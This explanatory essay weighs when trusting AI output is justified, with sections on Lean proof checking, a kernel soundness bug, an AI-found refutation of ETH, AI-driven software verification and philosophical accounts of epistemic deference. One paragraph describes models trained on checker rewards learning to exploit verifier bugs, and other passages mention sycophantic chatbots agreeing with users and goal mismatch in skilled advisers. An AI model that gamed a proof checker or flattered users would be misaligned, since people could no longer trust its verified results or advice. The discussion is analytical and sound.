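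According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), a tool called comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement of Fermat's Last Theorem as the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. This rules out Claude having proved an easier theorem under the same name.

People also need to check the axioms, the statements a proof assumes. Lean has a few standard ones, but an author can add more, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`.

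The kernel itself can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple sequence of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled a rare kind of definition, a mistake that made it possible to prove any statement. The developers say they released a fix one hour after receiving a formal report, in an account quoted by skybrian on the forum Tildes (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

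Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger different bugs in two checkers, but someone deliberately looking for bugs can write one that does. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent checker.

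Bugs in the checker matter for AI because developers often train models by rewarding them for proofs that it accepts. A model could happen to find a bug and learn to exploit it, much as the Go adversary learned to exploit KataGo. AI can also help developers find bugs before that happens. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more kernel bugs that developers found by having AI attack the kernel. After each repair, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new kernel, which is much easier than asking referees to reread old papers.

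### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows how machine checking and human checking can work together. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which is too many to try even for n = 100.

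Better algorithms exist, but under ETH they can improve only so much. In one version of ETH, there is some number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, attributes this version to Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999). Researchers believed ETH largely because nobody had found an algorithm that broke the limit. They used it to show that many other problems were hard too.

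On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves 3-SAT in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of conditions. The first factor grows slowly enough to ignore. In the second, the exponent divided by n is roughly log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore eventually falls below any fixed c, and ETH is false. The algorithm also works for conditions with any fixed number of variables, which refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH.

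The improvement appears only when there are far too many variables for it to be useful. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent at 65,536 variables is still n, which is no better than trying every choice. It falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI's model produced the refutation on 16 October and Lean had checked it by the next day. An Anthropic model found the core of a similar algorithm on the same date, and Anthropic published its own paper with Lean files hours after OpenAI did. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that no person had fully analysed the material when the companies announced their results.

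The computer scientist Stefan Szeider expected the proof to hold up, but pointed out that people still had to compare the statement in Lean with the claim in the paper. That comparison is harder than for Fermat's theorem, because the formal statement has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as one step. If the definition treated any arithmetic operation as a single step, however long the numbers, a program could pack an exponential number of cases into a few huge numbers and solve 3-SAT in few steps. Lean could accept a proof of this, but the result would not apply to real computers.

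Fortnow notes that the Lean proof for OpenAI's paper proves a somewhat weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH, but anyone who needs the paper's exact bound has to rely on the written proof.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that gave up the best possible bound. Their proofs show in ordinary mathematical language that ETH is false, so the result no longer depends on whether OpenAI chose the right definitions in Lean. A month after the announcement, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Before checking the proof himself, Fortnow had said it was safe to assume that the hypothesis was dead. His deference was reasonable given the Lean check and the follow-up proofs.

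### Proofs about software

A proof assistant can check claims about programs as well as numbers. A proof that a program never crashes can cover every possible input. The usual way to look for crashes is *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

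Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic notes that experts needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

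According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where outside code calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the property for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

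The proofs apply to the compiled machine code rather than the source code a programmer writes, so they also rule out errors introduced by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. But they cover only single-threaded test programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, in a simulated Linux environment, and only inputs up to a set size. A phone app that uses the same library on a different processor may benefit from the bug fixes, but the proofs do not apply to it.

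A guarantee against crashes is also limited because it doesn't rule out *logic bugs*, in which a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. For example, a library for unpacking compressed files could return an empty file every time and never crash. Some logic bugs are serious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports one in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let a chip run unverified firmware.

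To rule out a logic bug, someone first has to state what the program should do. In the same tests, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. The model found 11 of them by reviewing the code when it had to work out for itself which rule each program was meant to obey, and 20 when the researchers told it the rule.

Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. An AI can help write the specification, as Claude did, but the checker offers no protection if that specification is too weak. Starting from existing fuzz tests reduces this risk, because the libraries' developers had already decided what to test. For anything beyond crashes, a person who knows what the software is for needs to read the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

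### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty that a statement is true. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem usually needed new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. The medallists fear that AI companies will cut this process short in their rush to announce solutions. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

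Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people can interpret AI proofs afterwards, as they already do with difficult human ones. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

Fortnow gives a smaller example in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Fortnow had done by hand roughly what Lean's kernel does, so his story supports the medallists' distinction between checking and understanding. It also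 supports Nguyen's reply, because he did eventually understand the result.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, questions the declaration's premise. He thinks mathematicians have always differed in what they want. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and he does not think either group is wrong.

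The ETH refutation shows that people can come to understand a proof within days, but it had unusual advantages. It settled a question that mattered to hundreds of papers, and leading experts were eager to work on it. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, and few of them will get the same attention. Correct results that nobody can explain could accumulate as a kind of *intellectual debt*. AI may help reduce this debt, since Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs more clearly than OpenAI's model does.

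How much it matters to understand a proof depends on what someone wants from it. A programmer who needs a library that won't crash loses little by not understanding the proof, but a researcher who wants to know what else a new method can solve needs the idea behind it. Impagliazzo, who helped propose ETH, told AFP he would have preferred a human to refute it, because people can share the thinking that led them to a solution, and that thinking is often worth more than the solution (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*).

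## Philosophical accounts of when deference is rational

The override calculation shows whether a person or a model is more likely to be right when the two disagree. It leaves open what should happen to the person's own reasons once they follow the model, how they can know the model is better, and whether anything besides accuracy should count. Philosophers first worked on these questions with doctors, judges and scientists in mind, and some of their answers apply to machines better than others.

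### Replacing one's own reasons

When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, they agree to act on the arbitrator's ruling instead of their own views of the case. Arbitration would be pointless if they obeyed the ruling only when they thought it outweighed those views. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such a ruling a *preemptive* reason, because it replaces other reasons. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argued that when a person learns that a recognised authority holds a belief, that fact should replace all their own reasons for and against it.

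*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) summarises the main argument for preemption, which is that when an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person does best by adopting its view outright, and any compromise risks making them less accurate. In the earlier example, where the model is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, a person who kept their own answer in a random quarter of disagreements would be right 85% of the time, down from 90% if they always deferred.

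Raz's account fits orders better than beliefs. Arnon Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that authorities give preemptive reasons for belief, but argues that the analogy with political authority can't justify that claim. One difference is that a mistaken order, such as a TCAS advisory, can still be worth obeying because other people are counting on it, while a false belief about whether a patient has pneumonia has no such advantage.

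Preemption also gives odd results when the person and the authority agree, a problem Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it too. Under preemption, she should stop basing her belief on the proof and base it on the professor's opinion, although only the proof shows her why the theorem is true.

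A more serious worry is that experts may abuse their position. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this worry against both the original view and later repairs to it. A patient whose doctor harms them under the pretence of treatment may have good reasons for suspicion, but preemption would require the patient to set those reasons aside. In the Deception Chess games, a player who reasoned this way would have been easier for the liars to deceive. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of preemption that allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, so much depends on which cases those are.

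### Adding the AI's answer to other evidence

Preemption applies only to authorities, so its defenders first have to show that an AI can be one. Rico Hauswald argues that it can, in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his reason is that people's relation to AI shows the same knowledge gap, opacity and deference as their relation to human authorities. Bell reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) that Hauswald also cites things other than AI that people already defer to, even though those things have no beliefs or don't communicate by testimony.

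*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) replies that high accuracy doesn't give an AI genuine expertise, and denies that people would be obliged to rely on its predictions. Whether an AI counts as an expert matters less than this dispute suggests. A barometer is not an expert on the weather, but someone who ignores an accurate one will be caught in the rain more often. Bell likewise doubts that redefining "authority" helps anyone decide when to rely on an AI. He suggests treating the AI as if it were a human witness and checking whether the comparison holds on the points that matter.

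Lange agrees with Hauswald that some AI systems could be authorities, but thinks preemption is even riskier with them than with people. An authority can overlook something the user knows, and users of a very accurate AI are likely to assume that it has already considered their reasons. An AI also shows few of the warning signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that might lead someone to doubt a human expert. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favor of an AI's unexplained verdict also loses their grounds for the decision and gets no new ones from the AI.

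Lange therefore defends a *total evidence* view, on which an AI's output counts alongside the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
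- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. This procedure is closer to preemption than Lange's definition suggests, because the user's own reasons don't affect the answer when none of the four conditions holds. A defender of preemption could also accept the first two conditions as tests of whether the AI is an authority. The sharpest disagreement is about the fourth condition, which covers broken-leg cases.

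Lange also expects the total evidence view to preserve experts' skills, since they must stay alert enough to notice when a condition applies. That depends on whether they stay alert. The radiologists who read mammograms with some deliberately wrong suggestions were free to reject them, but most still gave wrong answers when the suggestion was wrong.

### The expert principle

Probability theory makes the disagreement more precise. Haim Gaifman and Ned Hall studied a principle that says what it means to treat a source as an expert on a claim A:

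P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x.

Someone who treats a weather service as an expert, and knows only that it gives a 70% chance of rain, should also believe that the chance is 70%. Usually, though, people know other things as well. If e stands for this other evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A = x / (1 − x) × P(e | A, x) / P(e | not A, x).

The last fraction compares how often evidence like e turns up when A is true with how often it turns up when A is false, among cases where the expert gives probability x. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the person should stay at x. The expert's number then *screens off* the other evidence: once the number is known, the evidence makes no difference. Here preemption and total evidence lead to the same probability.

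Chess engines' evaluations come close to this. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* notes that they can be expressed as probabilities of winning and drawing instead of in pawns. Suppose a side that is ahead by a pawn and a half scores 85% on average when two engines finish the game. A club player who thinks that side's king looks exposed should still expect it to score 85%. The engine has already taken the king's position into account and searched the possible attacks, so positions with exposed-looking kings should do about as well as others with the same evaluation.

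The worry about the exposed king would matter if two club players were going to finish the game, because people find such a king hard to defend and the engine's number is based on perfect play. So whether an expert's number screens off a piece of evidence depends on the question as well as the expert.

Screening off fails completely for a driver looking at a flooded road. Suppose that one in a thousand roads that an app shows as open is impassable, and that drivers see deep water on half of these but on only one in 10,000 of the passable ones. Deep water is then 5,000 times as likely on an impassable road (0.5 / 0.0001), so the odds that this road is impassable are 5,000 to 999, a probability of about 83%. The driver should turn back, however good the app's record is, because nearly all of that record comes from dry roads.

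Hall also distinguished experts worth following because they have more information from those worth following because they are better at judging what the information shows. With the second kind, a person who has extra evidence should adopt the probability the expert would give after hearing it. A driver usually can't tell a navigation app about the water and get a new estimate, but a chatbot user can describe a new fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. This helps only if the chatbot judges the fact on its merits. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, a problem Bell mentions, so they may agree with whatever the user brings up.

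People who could correctly estimate how much their other evidence adds to a model's prediction would never expect to lose accuracy by using all of it. Benter came close in horse racing because he had thousands of past results from which to estimate how much the public odds added to his model. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have misjudged this by treating evidence they shared with the AI as independent.

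The accuracy argument is therefore best read as advice for people who weigh evidence badly. Preemption prevents them from using evidence that adds to the model's, but it also protects them from acting on evidence that only seems to. A good compromise is to set aside any reason the model has probably taken into account and to act on a strong reason it could not have considered.

### Reliability without understanding

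*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended it to computer simulations as *computational reliabilism*. Opacity was a problem with simulations before modern AI. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who coined "epistemic opacity", compared early neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random sampling. Physicists used these simulations even when they could not follow them in practice.

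Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can show a simulation is reliable by testing it against known results, checking that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, looking at how similar programs have performed, and drawing on expert knowledge. None of this requires following the program from input to output. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) defends a similar conclusion about AI in science, that trust doesn't require full transparency. It argues against Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks philosophers still have no satisfactory account of such trust.

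A standard objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a clairvoyant whose powers are perfectly reliable although he has no evidence that they are. When Norman suddenly believes that the president is in New York, he is right, but his belief seems irrational. A user who trusts an accurate chatbot without any evidence of its accuracy is in a similar position. Durán and Formanek's tests help by giving people evidence that a program is reliable.

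Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for them, however reliable the machine is. But if someone compares an unlabelled thermometer with a good one 500 times and the readings match, the thermometer seems to justify beliefs about the temperature even though no manufacturer accepts responsibility for it. Sparrow could reply that the person who tested it has taken on the responsibility. That would make the requirement easy to meet, but it would still rule out trusting a chatbot that the user has never tested and whose maker disclaims responsibility for its answers.

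The harder problem is deciding which past cases count as similar. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, cites skin-cancer programs that learned to associate cancer with rulers in photographs, because doctors more often place a ruler beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show cancer. A ruler appears in 80 of the cancer photographs and in 45 of the other 900. A program that looks only for rulers will classify 935 of the 1,000 correctly.

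Now suppose people photograph their own skin at home, without rulers. If a tenth of them have cancer, the program will still be right 90% of the time, but it will miss every cancer. Its record on clinic photographs is evidence of how it will do on other clinic photographs, but is almost worthless for home photographs. A user who knew that the program relied on rulers would see this, but a user of an opaque program might compare home photographs with clinic ones and notice only that both show moles.

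A model's reliability can justify believing its output even when people don't fully understand the model. But some understanding of what the model depends on helps them choose the right track record to judge it by. Without that understanding, they have to test the model under the conditions in which they will use it and count separately each kind of error that matters to them.

### How a novice can choose an expert

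People often have to choose an expert in a field they can't judge. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and track records, and the opinions of other experts. According to Bell, Hauswald calls the version of this problem with machines the "subject/2-AI" problem.

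Most of this evidence is weaker for AI. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers objections better, but a chatbot can argue fluently for either side. Agreement between two AIs may mean little, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to have correlated errors. Benchmark scores and independent audits can serve as credentials if they cover the kind of question the novice is asking. However, the companies that publish an AI's scores often sell it, which gives them an interest in making it look reliable.

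Track records are the most promising evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a result without understanding how the expert reached it. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can look at the sky at the predicted time. A novice choosing between two AIs can likewise test them on questions whose answers will soon be known. This is harder for questions such as whether a contract will hold up in a dispute that may never happen.

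### Predicting the result but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up being able to foresee its moves. But they could still predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle* explains that as people become more confident in a program's skill, they become surer of the final result and less sure of the next move.

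A thought experiment shows how someone can predict that a program will win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose a spectator can't tell which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make, and so gives each a 5% chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move is probably bad if RandomBlue makes it, but Deep Blue's skill is a reason to think the move is good.

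This gives people a reason to follow advice they would have rejected from someone else, but only if the adviser is strong in the situation at hand. When KataGo did not respond to a threat to a ring of its stones, its strange move really was a mistake.

A more skilled adviser is more helpful only if its goal matches the user's, so as skill increases, a larger share of the user's remaining risk comes from a possible mismatch in goals. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the two goals match and a 10% chance that they are directly opposed. If the adviser achieves its goal 60% of the time, the user fails in 42% of cases, and opposed goals account for about a seventh of those failures. If the adviser's success rate rises to 99%, the user fails in 10.8% of cases, but opposed goals account for more than nine tenths of those failures.

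People knew that Deep Blue's goal was to win at chess, because its programmers had built it for that, and they knew it could do little else. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. People can be less sure of the goals and limits of an AI agent with access to someone's email and files. *Vingean uncertainty* adds that people who found a well-designed alien machine could infer that its makers were intelligent without knowing what it was for. They would still have no good reason to switch it on.

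### Acting on one's own values

Some arguments against deferring would apply even to a very accurate system. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, argues that relying on opaque algorithms can make a decision *inauthentic*, meaning that it goes against values the person sincerely holds. In one example, Hallie, a hiring manager, wants to find a good employee and to treat all applicants fairly. An algorithm cuts more than 250 applications to 15, and she hires someone who does the job well. But the algorithm may have rejected equally good people because of features unrelated to their ability. If so, Hallie has unknowingly acted against her commitment to fairness.

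This example is partly about accuracy. The algorithm did well at finding competent candidates, but Hallie also wanted a fair shortlist, and nobody had tested the algorithm for fairness. Better testing could reveal the problem, and Karlan recommends that users learn more about how such systems tend to fail.

Another of Karlan's examples is harder to treat this way. Georgia, a graduate student in philosophy, searches online for advice on whether to switch to law. Law schools have secretly paid the search company to favour articles that recommend law. The articles are accurate, but Georgia wanted a representative range of views and didn't get one. Karlan calls her decision inauthentic, but resists saying the same when an ordinary search happens to return the same articles. This is difficult to defend, because the articles are equally one-sided in both cases. The law schools' manipulation makes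 the first case worse, but that is a separate issue from whether her decision fits her values.

Karlan thinks the danger is greatest when a decision is complex, the algorithm is opaque, the user knows little about it, and it shapes the decision without fully making it. He doesn't conclude that people should always avoid such systems. If an algorithm helps a car avoid a pedestrian, saving a life matters more than whether the driver's decision was authentic.

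Ferreira argues that following guidance we don't understand need not undermine our agency. People already rely on a *division of deliberative labour*, in which some work out what to do and others act on the result. A child who avoids a hot stove because a parent said so is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. Likewise, a bank manager can use an algorithm's risk ratings to make good loans without being able to explain the ratings. Insisting on understanding would limit people to the goals they could reach by their own reasoning.

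Ferreira accepts that this is second best, because people who don't understand the guidance struggle to extend it to new cases. A child who knows only the rule about the stove may still touch a hot iron. Ferreira also assumes that the process serves a worthwhile end. The reply therefore works well for people who know what they want and need help getting it, but less well for Georgia, who is still deciding what she wants. Karlan suggests that someone who always leaves a kind of decision to an algorithm may eventually have no values of their own in that area.

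### Moral questions

Deferring to a machine seems especially strange on moral questions. If someone stops eating meat only because a chatbot said it was wrong, they may be doing the right thing but can't say why. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that we should want moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs, partly because acting well involves acting for the right reasons. It is also hard to show that a system deserves deference on moral questions, because nobody can score its answers as they would its weather forecasts. Some users seem to treat moral questions differently. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) found that people's moral attitudes affected how much they deferred in ethically sensitive situations.

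But many moral decisions depend on facts, such as whether fish feel pain, and people can defer on those while judging for themselves what follows from them. Advice can also correct a known bias. Someone deciding a dispute between a friend and a stranger may have good reason to trust an outsider's judgement over their own.

### Intellectual debt

A person can be right to follow an unexplained answer even if society loses something when everyone does. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the title term for what builds up when people use answers without knowing why they work. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Using such an answer early can be well worth it, just as borrowing money can, and Zittrain says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it.

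One drawback of unexplained systems is that people can't predict how they will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT made changes no person would notice to a photograph of a cat, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. Interactions between systems can also cause problems. In 2011, two Amazon sellers had automatic pricing rules for the same used biology book. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Both rules were simple enough to understand, so explaining each system separately may not be enough to predict how they will behave together.

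Zittrain worries most that research will stop seeking explanations altogether. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while academics who want to explain those answers can't get access to the data. An individual user has little reason to consider this risk, because refusing one good answer does almost nothing to preserve basic science.

Zittrain therefore proposes a public "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained answers. Companies whose systems reach a certain level of public use would deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. Access alone would not make a complex model understandable, but researchers could test where it fails and decide which explanations are most urgent. They could start with programs that make health predictions and leave alone one that invents pizza recipes.
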